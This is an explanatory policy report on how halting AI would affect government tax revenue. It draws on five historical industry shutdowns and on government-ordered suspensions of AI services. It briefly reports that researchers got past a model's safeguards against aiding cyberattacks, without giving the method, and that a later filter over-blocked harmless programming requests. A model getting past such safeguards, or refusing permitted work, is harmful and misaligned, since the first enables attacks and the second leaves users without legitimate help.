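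AI seems to have replaced little taxed work in the United States as of 2026, so halting it now would bring back very little wage tax. Individual income tax receipts rose by 7.1% in the last fiscal year and payroll taxes by 3.6%, according to Freedom Bunker. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced job cuts between January and October, in a labour force of about 170 million.

The percentages also don't show any growth that AI causes. Suppose an economy without AI produces 100 and pays 16.8 in tax. With monopoly prices and no new jobs, tax falls to 15.5% of GDP. If AI has made the economy 5% larger, the government collects 16.3, and a complete reversal raises revenue by 0.5. If AI has made it 15% larger, the government collects 17.8, and the reversal lowers revenue by 1.0. The reversal leaves revenue unchanged if AI has made the economy about 8% larger.

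### When AI makes the economy larger

In July 2026, economists John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of Yale University's Budget Lab estimated how growth would affect federal revenue. If AI spreads rapidly, revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion (3.3%) higher than the Congressional Budget Office projects, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers and owners of capital kept their 2026 shares of national income.

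Much of the difference comes from tax rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists top federal rates of 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. People also hold much of their capital in retirement accounts and other vehicles that protect it from tax. The rapid scenario assumes that GDP grows by 3.3% a year. In the Budget Lab's slow scenario, revenue barely changes.

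If a halt in 2030 undid both the growth and the shift away from wages, the treasury would lose the $216 billion. If the growth disappeared but labour's share stayed low, it would lose about $430 billion, because it would still collect less from each dollar of income. Even the larger figure is only a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year.

Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* describes a bigger effect, in which a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% over ten years. The gains could be smaller if income shifts to lightly taxed capital and more people leave work and claim benefits. If stopping AI reversed the full reduction, it would cost the government about 4% of GDP a year.

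Over a longer period, the tax on growth can far exceed any wage tax that a halt restores. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, follow four scenarios for 30 years:

| What AI does | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
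| Raises all incomes in proportion | 0.5 points | None | 39% of GDP lower |
| Raises only the top fifth's incomes | 0.5 points | None | 49% lower |
| Does the same, and costs jobs while new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | 49% lower |
| Raises only the capital income of the top fifth, with permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | 49% lower |

In the mildest scenario, higher tax revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 points of the 39-point improvement. About 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For instance, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept slower spending growth for decades, and if they didn't, much of the improvement would disappear even if AI weren't halted.

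The debt estimate is no worse with 2% fewer workers because the paper assumes that others make up the missing work, for example by working longer hours, so GDP stays the same. A government's budget might therefore not suffer when AI displaces people, in which case rehiring them would not improve it.

In the scenario with permanent job losses, growth is twice as fast but the debt falls no further, because the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate at about 10% on new investments that earn only a normal return, and at 28% on existing assets and exceptional profits. They assume an equal split, which gives 19%, and lower it to 15% to allow for evasion. If the rate were instead 25.9%, the average federal tax rate for the top fifth of households, the debt would be lower by 94% of GDP rather than 49%.

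Suppose the government withdraws AI at the end of those 30 years. AI has raised GDP from 100 to 135, and the tax on the extra 35, at 15%, is 5.25. If wages make up 60% of an economy of 100, the missing 6% of workers would earn 3.6 at average pay. Taxed at 20.6%, the average for all households, they would pay about 0.75. If all the growth disappeared, the government would lose seven times as much tax as it gained from those workers. Even this overstates the gain, because it ignores the tax the government was collecting on the capital that replaced them.

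The debt would also become harder to service. The CBO expects it to reach 175% of GDP in three decades, so the scenario leaves it at 126%. If GDP then fell from 135 to 100, the debt would rise to 170% of GDP even without new borrowing.

A halt probably wouldn't destroy 30 years of growth, because ordinary software and the medicines and industrial designs that companies had developed with AI would still exist. But if even a quarter of the extra output depended on running AI, the government would lose about 1.3 in tax, more than the returning workers would pay.

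### Countries that depend on taxing wages

In an article republished by the Hindustan Times, The Economist calculated what would happen to tax revenue if AI cut labour's share of national income by ten percentage points. Of the big countries it modelled, Italy would do worst, losing $90 billion a year in tax and needing another $200 billion to replace the earnings of people displaced by AI, a total of about 10% of GDP. France and Germany would do almost as badly. The United States would be less affected, and Australia and South Korea would be affected relatively little because they tax capital fairly heavily.

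Reversing the calculation suggests that Italy's treasury has the most to gain from a halt. The largest AI companies are foreign, so Italy would lose little tax on their profits. A halt that fully restored labour's share would bring back $90 billion and remove the need for the $200 billion. In Australia or South Korea, the government would exchange tax on capital for a similar amount of tax on wages.

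The article lists slowing or stopping AI adoption as one way for tax systems to cope, but describes taxing the gains as more likely. It also cautions that a government needn't become poorer when taxes fall as a share of GDP. If real GDP rises by 30% and real tax revenue by 20%, the government takes a smaller share of the economy but has more to spend. A finance minister therefore can't learn much about the effects of a halt from the Italian figures without an estimate of growth.

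Taxes on AI itself would add little to the loss at present. The Economist estimates that American consumers and businesses spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, compared with a wage bill of $16 trillion. A 10% tax on that spending would raise at most $70 billion. The government could raise the same amount by increasing the tax rate on wages by less than half a percentage point.

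### If governments change what they tax

Governments may change what they tax before the wage-tax base shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces human labour. Anton Korinek has since joined the AI company Anthropic.

If a government replaced its taxes on wages with a consumption tax, its revenue would fall less when people lost their jobs and rise less when they were rehired. Suppose the tax is 20% of spending. A displaced employee who lives on $40,000 a year of public benefits and spends all of it pays $8,000. If the same person returns to a $100,000 job and spends $80,000 a year, they pay $16,000. Rehiring brings in $8,000 more tax, compared with $30,300 under the payroll and income taxes in the earlier example. The government saves the $40,000 in benefits under either system.

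RAND suggests replacing the employer's share of payroll tax with a higher tax on business income, so that hiring a person no longer costs more in tax than buying software. This would roughly double the effective tax rate on business income. It would protect the budget while AI spreads, but halting AI would then cost the government more, because it would lose more tax revenue from AI profits and recover less from the wages of people hired to replace AI.

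In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood say that a good tax on AI must distinguish final services from investment in production. That approach would tax a consumer's AI subscription but not a factory's AI system. Stopping AI would end the direct revenue from subscriptions, while revenue from the factory would fall later, when it had less to sell to consumers.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing human consumption may then raise too little. They treat the tax on such systems as a harvesting problem, like a forester's decision about how much timber to cut each year and how much to leave growing. The best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. An uncut forest keeps growing, but AI systems that a government has switched off produce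 nothing to reinvest, so a shutdown doesn't increase what the government can tax later.

### How quickly wages would return

Research on people who lose their jobs gives reason to doubt a quick recovery. Dynan and colleagues review a large literature showing that these workers' earnings often stay lower for years. Feigenbaum and Gross found that American telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches tended, a decade later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Mei and Rindels found that workers who lose their jobs to new technology suffer larger long-term losses than other people who lose their jobs.

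None of those operators could return to the switchboard, but withdrawing AI would reopen many of the jobs it had replaced. An accountant out of work for a year could probably start again within weeks. After ten years, many former accountants would have retired or found other work, and firms that had stopped hiring juniors would have few people ready for senior posts. Dynan and colleagues point out that junior jobs can serve as apprenticeships, so a profession that uses AI for its junior work may lose its means of training people.

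Tax revenue can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. Autor and colleagues found that American areas exposed to competition from Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment later, but almost entirely because new people entered those labour markets. The newcomers' taxes count as much as those of the workers they replaced. Training new people takes time, however, and the government loses the tax on AI the day AI stops.

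In RAND's scenario with monopoly prices, if AI is halted after displacing 10% of workers, and they have found no new jobs, the government immediately loses the extra business tax, worth 0.2% of GDP. The labour tax that can be recovered returns in equal thirds at the end of each of the first three years. Unfinished work also reduces income elsewhere, which costs the treasury another 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% of GDP in those years. The timing and these disruption costs are illustrative.

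In one case, wages recover fully after three years. In the other, half the loss of labour tax is permanent. The table shows the change in revenue as a percentage of GDP, compared with leaving AI in service:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Each later year | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages recover fully | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Half the loss is permanent | −0.7 | −0.25 | +0.1 | +0.55 | +0.25 |

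The first year costs the United States about $225 billion in both cases. The treasury makes up its losses early in the fourth year with full recovery, and in the fifth if half the loss is permanent. Because higher earners pay higher rates, people's income tax could fall by half without their pay falling by half. A lawyer who returns to work at two-thirds of the old salary may already pay close to half as much income tax as before.

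If the government lifts the halt after three years, it has lost 0.1% of GDP in the better case and 0.85% in the worse one, and AI can then displace the same people again. So a short halt loses money even where AI has badly damaged the tax base. The result would be worse if employers knew the halt was temporary, because a company that expects its AI back in a year has little reason to train new staff and is more likely to pay overtime or postpone the work.

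If displaced workers had found new jobs before the halt, employers would have to compete for staff who already had work, and the government would lose the full 1.0% of GDP every year. With the same disruption costs, a three-year halt would cost the government 4% of GDP. Neither calculation includes a lasting loss of growth.

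## Five industries that governments stopped or cut

In the calculations so far, an industry stops when the government orders it to, and the treasury bears only the cost of the stop itself. In practice, governments have delayed closures for years, and some have had to pay the owners long afterwards. The five cases differ in who owned the industry, how much the budget depended on it, and whether it could sell its product later. Norway planned to resume within months and Macau within weeks, while the closures in Ecuador, the Netherlands and Germany had no end date.

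### Norway's oil cut in 2020

In spring 2020, pandemic restrictions reduced world oil demand by almost a quarter, and prices fell by about 70% in four months. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers agreed to pump less, and Norway followed. It would cut production by 250,000 barrels a day in June and by 134,000 a day from July to December, or 13% and then 7% of the output the government had expected, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Reducing oil production on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2020).

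The ministry also gave a larger figure, a reduction of 300,000 barrels a day by December. But more than half of that came from new fields that operators had postponed opening until 2021, partly because of infection control.

The ministry made the cut by lowering the production permits of individual oil fields. Norwegian law already allowed this when important public interests required it, and the ministry announced no compensation. Each company lost sales in proportion to its stake in the affected fields. The state bore most of the loss, through its own stakes and the 78% tax it would have collected on the companies' profits.

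The loss was small. The cut came to about 32 million barrels, worth roughly 11 billion kroner at the oil price assumed in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Revised National Budget* (2020). Even if the state had borne the whole loss, it would have been about 0.1% of its sovereign wealth fund. The ministry expected net cash flow from petroleum to drop from 257 billion kroner in 2019 to 98 billion in 2020, and the withheld oil could explain at most 7% of that drop. The rest came mainly from lower prices and tax relief for the industry. To cover the costs of the pandemic, the government planned to transfer 480 billion kroner from the fund to the budget, about twice as much as the year before.

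Norway could also expect to get the money back. North Sea oil was selling for around $25 a barrel in May 2020, and futures prices implied nearly $50 by 2025, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2020* (2020). That rise of about 15% a year was far above the rate of interest, so under Hotelling's rule it was more profitable to sell later. Prices then recovered much faster than futures prices had implied. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $42 in 2020 and $71 in 2021, so Norway probably gained by delaying some of its sales.

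The limit restricted output less than the government had planned. Norway slightly exceeded it in July, met it in August, and produced well below it in September and October because of maintenance, technical faults and a strike (S&P Global Platts, *NORWAY DATA*, 2020). The limit probably held back no oil in those two months. Because of the new Johan Sverdrup field, Norway produced more oil in every month to October than in the same month a year earlier. The restrictions expired at the end of 2020, and output in January 2021 was 9% higher than in January 2020 (Adomaitis, *Norway's January Gas Production Exceeds Forecasts*, 2021).

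Temporary petroleum tax relief cost about 30 billion kroner in the revised 2020 budget, nearly three times the value of the withheld oil. Petoro credits the relief with reviving investment projects that companies had put on hold. The government introduced it in response to the price crash, so it shouldn't be counted as a cost of the production cut. But a government that halts a large industry during a slump can expect companies in that industry to ask for similar help.

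### Ecuador's vote to close an oil block

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to extract oil from the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini fields (the ITT block), which lie under part of Yasuní National Park in the Amazon rainforest. In return, he asked other countries for $3.6 billion, about half of what his government expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 Ecuador had received only about $13 million, and Correa withdrew the offer.

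Every country would have benefited from the forest and the avoided emissions whether or not it paid, so each had a reason to let others pay. A country that asked the world to pay for its AI halt would face the same problem.

The state company Petroecuador began producing oil there in 2016. In the first four months of 2023, the block produced about 50,600 barrels a day, according to Argus Media. That August, about 59% of voters chose to close it, and the constitutional court gave Petroecuador a year to do so. Mongabay (2024) reported that the company had expected to earn around $14 billion from the block over the next 20 years, an average of about $700 million a year.

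Petroecuador belongs to the state, so the government would bear the whole loss. Ecuador had no fund like Norway's, and it uses the US dollar, so its central bank can't create money to cover a deficit. Vice-minister of finance Daniel Falconí said the country needed time to replace the revenue. President Daniel Noboa suggested a moratorium on the closure because the government needed money for its war on drug gangs, according to BNamericas' *Ecuador's president could postpone decision to close ITT oil block*.

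Petroecuador closed the first well on 28 August 2024, around the time it was meant to have closed them all, and had closed ten by the end of the year. According to AméricaEconomía, the government now planned to close the 246 wells by December 2029 and finish the rest of the work by 2034, at a total cost of $1.345 billion.

Ecuador would have had to seal the wells eventually, so the vote only made it pay for this sooner. That can still be costly for a government short of money. If it borrows at 10% interest and pays a $1.345 billion bill 20 years early, it loses about $1.1 billion in present value.

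Delaying the closure, on the other hand, preserves a lot of revenue. Suppose the block would earn the same amount every year for 20 years, and the government again discounts at 10%. The first five years account for 45% of the present value, so keeping the block open for five more years avoids nearly half the loss. Oil can be left in the ground and sold later, but that gives the government no reason to close the block sooner, because the closure is meant to be permanent.

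In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to stop operations in the block immediately, to protect Indigenous groups living nearby in voluntary isolation. A year later the government was still allowing extraction, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The campaign group Yasunidos had meanwhile asked Ecuador's constitutional court to enforce the vote (Human Rights Watch, *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum*, 2025).

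The block averaged 43,000 barrels a day in the first four months of 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*. That was only 3.6% less than a year before and 15% less than before the vote, and part of the decline probably came from ageing wells. La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026) reports that in August the Waorani people were demanding that the government speed up the dismantling. High oil prices in 2026 had made the closure more expensive. At $90 a barrel, 43,000 barrels a day would sell for $1.4 billion a year, twice the average in Petroecuador's estimate.

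### The gas left at Groningen

Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, is Europe's largest gas field outside Russia. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, operated it. According to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the treasury had received about €363 billion from the field since the 1960s, while the two companies had made a profit of around €66 billion. The government's share was therefore about 85%, similar to Norway's.

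Extracting gas from the Groningen field caused earthquakes. According to IISD's *Aftershock in Groningen*, damage reports rose from hundreds to thousands a year after the strongest earthquake, which struck near the village of Huizinge in 2012. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2023 that the government and the companies had put revenue and energy security ahead of public safety. The state took a large share of the gas revenue, so it had a financial stake in continued extraction. The Netherlands could afford to lose the money, yet it took another decade after Huizinge to end normal production.

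By then the state had little annual revenue left to lose. The field produced almost 80 billion cubic metres a year at its peak in the 1970s and still about 54 billion in 2013. The government capped output at 2.8 billion in the last year of normal production, according to NewsBase's *Dutch Senate clears law on Groningen's permanent closure*. At an illustrative price of €0.30 per cubic metre and an 85% share of the proceeds, the state would have received about €14 billion from 2013's output and €0.7 billion from the final year's.

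Normal production ended in October 2023. The government kept the wells available for another year in case of severe cold or a gas shortage, and a law required the field to close completely by 1 October 2024, according to Offshore Technology. The Senate approved the law in April 2024, after a delay over which the responsible minister, Hans Vijlbrief, threatened to resign. Senators also asked him to commit to more permits for the liquefied natural gas terminal at Eemshaven, NL Times (2024) reported. Most of the profit from producing imported gas goes to other countries.

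About 450 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas remain in the field. At €0.30 per cubic metre, the gas would sell for €135 billion, and the state's 85% share would be about €115 billion before extraction costs. This is much more than the Netherlands could have earned in the near future, because pumping quickly would have increased the risk of earthquakes.

This gas is still in the ground after the wells were sealed. The law bars production from resuming (Voříšek, 2024, *Production at the EU's largest gas field ends for good*), but a later parliament could repeal it and let companies drill new wells. In December 2020, Norway's Tor field became the first on the Norwegian shelf to resume production after its owners had permanently shut it, according to Petoro. The Netherlands gave up the ability to restart quickly and cheaply. Open wells could supply gas during a cold winter, whereas new ones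 would need money, permits and probably years of work. They would also need the consent of a region where houses are damaged and people have little trust in the state.

The cost of compensation remains uncertain. In 2018, when the government planned to end production by 2030, Shell and ExxonMobil agreed not to claim for the gas left in the ground. The government then brought the date forward, and the companies asked an arbitration court to decide whether it owed them compensation (Reuters, 2024). They also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. ExxonMobil used a Belgian subsidiary, and Shell filed in December 2025, according to IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure*. The Netherlands had left the treaty earlier that year, but it protects existing investments for another 20 years.

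The companies also cite the early closure as a reason not to pay €550 million for reinforcing houses and €167 million for improving life in the province, according to the campaign group SOMO's *Shell and ExxonMobil pay billions to shareholders, but stop earthquake compensation*. If they succeed, the state may have to pay the €717 million itself. An AI company that had promised to pay for harm out of future profits could raise the same objection if the government stopped its service early.

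### Germany's nuclear exit

A nuclear reactor is more like an AI service than an oil field is, because a reactor earns money only while it runs. Most of Germany's reactors belonged to the German companies RWE, E.ON and EnBW and to Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall.

In the early 2000s, Germany first agreed with nuclear operators to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law set how much electricity each reactor could still generate, and companies could transfer some of this allowance between reactors. A company that switched off a reactor for a year lost that year's generating time, but it could use the unsold allowance later.

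In 2010 Angela Merkel's government reversed course and let the reactors run longer. It also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel, which it expected to raise about €2.3 billion a year, less than 1% of federal revenue. A year later, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the government closed eight reactors and set dates for the others to close by 2022. The fixed dates kept companies from using all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002.

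The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit in 2016 but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some of the lost allowances and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. Parliament responded in 2018 with a law that would pay up to €1 billion. The court rejected this as inadequate in 2020, as World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* describes, and the government negotiated a settlement in 2021:

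| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |
| Total | about €2.43 billion |

According to Greentech Media, Vattenfall and RWE received most of their money for electricity they could no longer sell, while the smaller payments covered investments. At 5% interest, €2.43 billion paid in 2021 was worth about €1.5 billion in 2011, when Germany ordered the nuclear exit.

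As a foreign investor, Vattenfall also had a claim that its German rivals could not bring. In 2012 it started an arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty and demanded €4.7 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company dropped this case as part of the settlement, and it received about 30% of what it had claimed. It is hard to say how much the arbitration added, because the German court had already ordered compensation for some of the same losses. But it gave Vattenfall a second chance to win compensation if the court's remedy proved too small.

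The fuel tax brought in nothing in the end. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government had lacked the power to impose it, and the government had to refund about €6.3 billion plus interest. The refund was unrelated to closing the reactors, but it was more than twice as large as the compensation. A government that creates a tax for a new industry, such as AI, should check that it can keep the money before counting on it.

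Germany went ahead with its nuclear exit even after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. The government let the last three reactors run for three and a half months beyond the deadline, then closed them in April 2023. The 2002 phase-out had not lasted beyond the first change of policy, even though the companies had accepted it. Fukushima then changed public opinion, and by 2022 the companies had planned for closure and taken the compensation, so they had less reason to fight for their reactors.

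### Macau's fifteen days without casinos

Macau depends on casinos more than most oil states depend on oil. Gaming taxes usually provide more than 80% of government revenue, according to the industry news service GGRAsia (2020). Six private operators ran the casinos under government concessions, and three of them had American parent companies.

On 4 February 2020 the Macao government ordered all casinos to close from midnight to slow the spread of Covid-19. They could reopen after 15 days, or take up to 30 more days if they weren't ready, according to the Macao Government Information Bureau (2020). On the first day of reopening, 29 of the 39 casinos opened.

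The 2020 budget assumed about 98 billion patacas of gaming tax, or roughly $12 billion, so fifteen days' worth would be 4 billion patacas. In March the government predicted a deficit of 39 billion for the year, instead of the surplus of nearly 21 billion it had planned. The closure could explain at most about 7% of this 60 billion change. Most of the rest came from the collapse in tourism and the cost of supporting the economy.

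Casino takings show how weak demand had become. GGRAsia reported that they fell from 22.1 billion patacas in January to 3.1 billion in February, when the casinos were open for 14 days. At January's daily rate, the casinos would have taken about 10 billion in those 14 days, so they earned less than a third of the normal amount even when the government let them operate.

Mainland China had stopped issuing many of the visas that Macau's visitors needed, so the casinos would have lost most of their customers even without the closure. The closure itself therefore cost the government well below 4 billion patacas in revenue. Norway's cut cost little for the same reason. Both governments acted when their industries could sell little anyway, so their experience is a poor guide to stopping AI during a boom.

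Casino takings stayed low long after the closure ended. They were about 60 billion patacas in 2020, 79% less than in 2019, and fell to about 42 billion in 2022. The government closed the casinos again in July of that year, for 12 days. By 2024 takings had recovered to about 227 billion, still more than a fifth below 2019.

Macau could afford this because it had saved. Its financial reserves stood at 579 billion patacas at the end of 2019, nearly six times the gaming tax it had budgeted for 2020, and the government said it would draw on them to cover the deficit. If gaming tax fell by 80%, the reserves would replace the missing revenue for about seven years. Macau didn't recover the lost income, though, because customers who stayed away in 2020 didn't make up for the missed gambling in 2023.

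The operators had a strong reason to cooperate because their concessions were due to expire in 2022 and each needed a new one from the government. Suing over 15 days of lost business could have put the whole company at risk. Macau taxes the casinos' gross takings, so the treasury lost revenue on every day without customers, but an operator also paid tax on its takings while it was making a loss. A token tax on AI sales would divide the losses in a similar way.

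### The cases compared

| Case | Could the industry sell its product later? | Owners | Revenue at stake | Who bore the loss | Compensation | Did the stop hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian oil, 2020 | Yes | Companies and the state | About 11 billion kroner of sales, or 0.1% of the state's fund | Mostly the state | None offered | Yes, until it expired |
| Yasuní, from 2023 | Only if Ecuador reversed the closure | The state | About $700 million of sales a year | The state | None; the 2007 request for payment failed | No; output was only 15% lower by early 2026 |
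| Groningen, closed in 2024 | Only if the Netherlands reversed the closure | Shell and ExxonMobil, with about 85% of profits going to the state | Large in 2013, under €1 billion a year by 2023 | Mostly the state | Shell and ExxonMobil are seeking it | Yes, after years of gradual cuts |
| German reactors, from 2011 | No | Private companies and the Swedish state | Fuel tax of under 1% of federal revenue, later refunded | The companies at first, then partly taxpayers | About €2.43 billion | Yes, after the reversal of 2010 |
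| Macau casinos, 2020 | No | Private companies, some foreign | Over 80% of government revenue | The operators and the state | None reported | Yes, for the planned 15 days |

Whether a government could sell the output later doesn't explain which stops lasted. Germany and Macau closed industries that could never make up the lost hours, while Ecuador failed to close one whose oil would have stayed in the ground. Only Norway benefited from being able to sell later, because only Norway planned to resume producing something it could store.

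The total loss is more informative than the share of the budget, which explains little on its own. Macau shut the source of most of its revenue overnight, but 15 days of gaming tax was only about 3% of its annual revenue, and its reserves could have covered the loss more than a hundred times. Yasuní's sales amount to less than 2% of the roughly $40 billion that Ecuador's public sector collects each year, but closing it for good would cost Ecuador about $6 billion in present value at a 10% interest rate, or 15% of a year's public revenue, before deducting the cost of pumping the oil. Ecuador also lacked the savings to spread that loss over many years.

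Ecuador's failure has another possible explanation. Its voters imposed the closure on officials who wanted to keep the revenue, whereas the other four governments chose to stop. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a shortage of money from that of reluctant officials, and the shortage is itself one cause of officials' reluctance. The Dutch delay after Huizinge suggests that revenue can influence even a government that could manage without it.

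The owners' claims rested mainly on government promises, as compensation law would suggest. Germany had allotted its reactors an amount of electricity and then extended their lives, and the court awarded compensation because the government broke those commitments. The Netherlands had negotiated agreements about the end of production and belonged to an investment treaty. By contrast, Norway had kept the right to change production permits, and Macau's operators needed new concessions. A government that wants to be able to withdraw AI without paying much compensation should therefore write that power into its licences and data-centre agreements from the beginning.

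A slow closure also reduces the owners' claims, because they recover more of their investment before they close. Germany took 12 years after Fukushima to close its last reactor. If an AI company writes off its chips over five years, a five-year phase-out would let it recover most of what it spent on the chips it already owned, and it would know not to buy more. But a government that stops AI because a system is dangerous can't wait five years, so it may have to pay the owners more.

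These cases probably make stopping look easier than it is. All five governments at least announced a stop, and governments that rejected one because of the cost aren't included. The five governments' reasons also varied, from propping up the oil price to preventing infections and earthquakes, and two of the stops coincided with a collapse in demand.

No rival used any of these stops to overtake the country in military power or an important technology. The other large oil producers were cutting output at the same time as Norway, and Germany's purchases of electricity from its neighbours gave no country a lasting military advantage. A government considering an AI halt may expect a rival to keep developing models for weapons, cyberattacks and research. The net fiscal cost does not include that danger, which could deter a government from ordering a halt even if it could easily cover the cost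 from its savings.

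## AI services that were taken offline

Governments have stopped AI services far less often than they have closed oil fields, reactors or casinos. The best-documented orders are Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted four weeks, and a US order in June 2026 that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Each order affected one company's product, so neither is comparable to an oil state shutting all its wells, but they show how fast a government can act and what customers do afterwards.

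### The order against Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, mainly to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

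Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m., software that tried to use either model received an error message pointing to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The shutdown had taken less than five hours.

The government acted under its export control powers, which let it restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The United States didn't need a new law, and neither did Norway when it cut oil production.

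The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including rivals', could produce the same results. If other models can do the same work, withdrawing one does little harm to customers but also does little to reduce the danger.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

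### What customers did without it

All of Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so someone using Fable 5 in a chat window could pick another one. Switching took more work for companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called the model, redirect it to another model, and check whether customer contracts or industry rules required a review before the switch.

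How much users lost when Fable 5 went offline depended on their work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business case studies and found Fable 5 nearly indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model. But Anthropic had marketed Fable 5 mainly for software engineering, so programmers probably missed it more than business analysts did.

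Some customers had paid specifically to use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic offered a partial refund to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, which relied partly on what users said. Customers in the European Union reportedly got refunds more easily because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service. 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026) reports that many users who had paid $220 could recover only half.

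The model came back with more restrictions. A new filter blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon had reported, but it also stopped harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those to Opus 4.8. One model-testing group reported that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* says nobody had independently verified the result.

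Subscribers could at first spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and only until 7 July. After complaints, Anthropic extended their full access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to powerful new models, computing power for testing, and dedicated staff for joint research. The announcement mentions no compensation from the government.

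Anthropic had reasons to settle quickly, as Macau's casino operators did when their concessions were about to expire. It held federal contracts and had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove points out that open hostility with the government could have interfered with both.

### How much revenue was at stake

Anthropic's reported annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose between May and the end of July, to more than $65 billion according to one source cited by Reuters. The increase doesn't show that the suspension was harmless, because the company was growing fast anyway. Fable 5 had also been back for a month by the end of July, so the figure may not include any of the days when it was unavailable.

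If Fable 5 had made up a tenth of Anthropic's sales at a run rate of $65 billion, it would have brought in roughly $340 million over 19 days. It cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). If every customer had sent the same work to Opus 4.8 instead, Anthropic would still have collected half of the $340 million and lost $170 million.

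Even if all $170 million had been taxable profit, the federal government would have lost about $36 million in corporate tax, less than a thousandth of 1% of its annual revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic had promised subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge, so they wouldn't have paid more for it during much of the suspension. The computing power freed by the suspension could also serve other customers.

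The threat of another order could cost investors more than the first order did. They had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 1% fall would cost them nearly $10 billion, more than fifty times the lost sales in this example. Bove notes that the government's ability to turn off the models was a risk to the planned listing. A delayed listing would also postpone California's tax revenue from the shares that employees sell.

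Foreign customers lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong incentive to develop their own models or buy from less restrictive suppliers. If they do, the lasting cost to the US treasury would be the lost tax on those exports, which figures from June or July could not include. For a country that taxed its residents' use of American AI, the order would have been like an oil supplier closing a pipeline. Its treasury would have lost whatever tax users stopped paying, though most users could switch to another American model.

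### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have studied Italy's ban more closely, partly because it affected Italy but not its neighbours. In March 2023, after a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' chat histories and personal information, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to their data being used in training.

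In both Italy and the United States, the company shut down more than the order required. The Italian authority had restricted the use of personal data, and the US government had restricted access by foreigners. A government that wants a narrow restriction may get a much wider shutdown if the company cannot separate the affected users or data from the rest.

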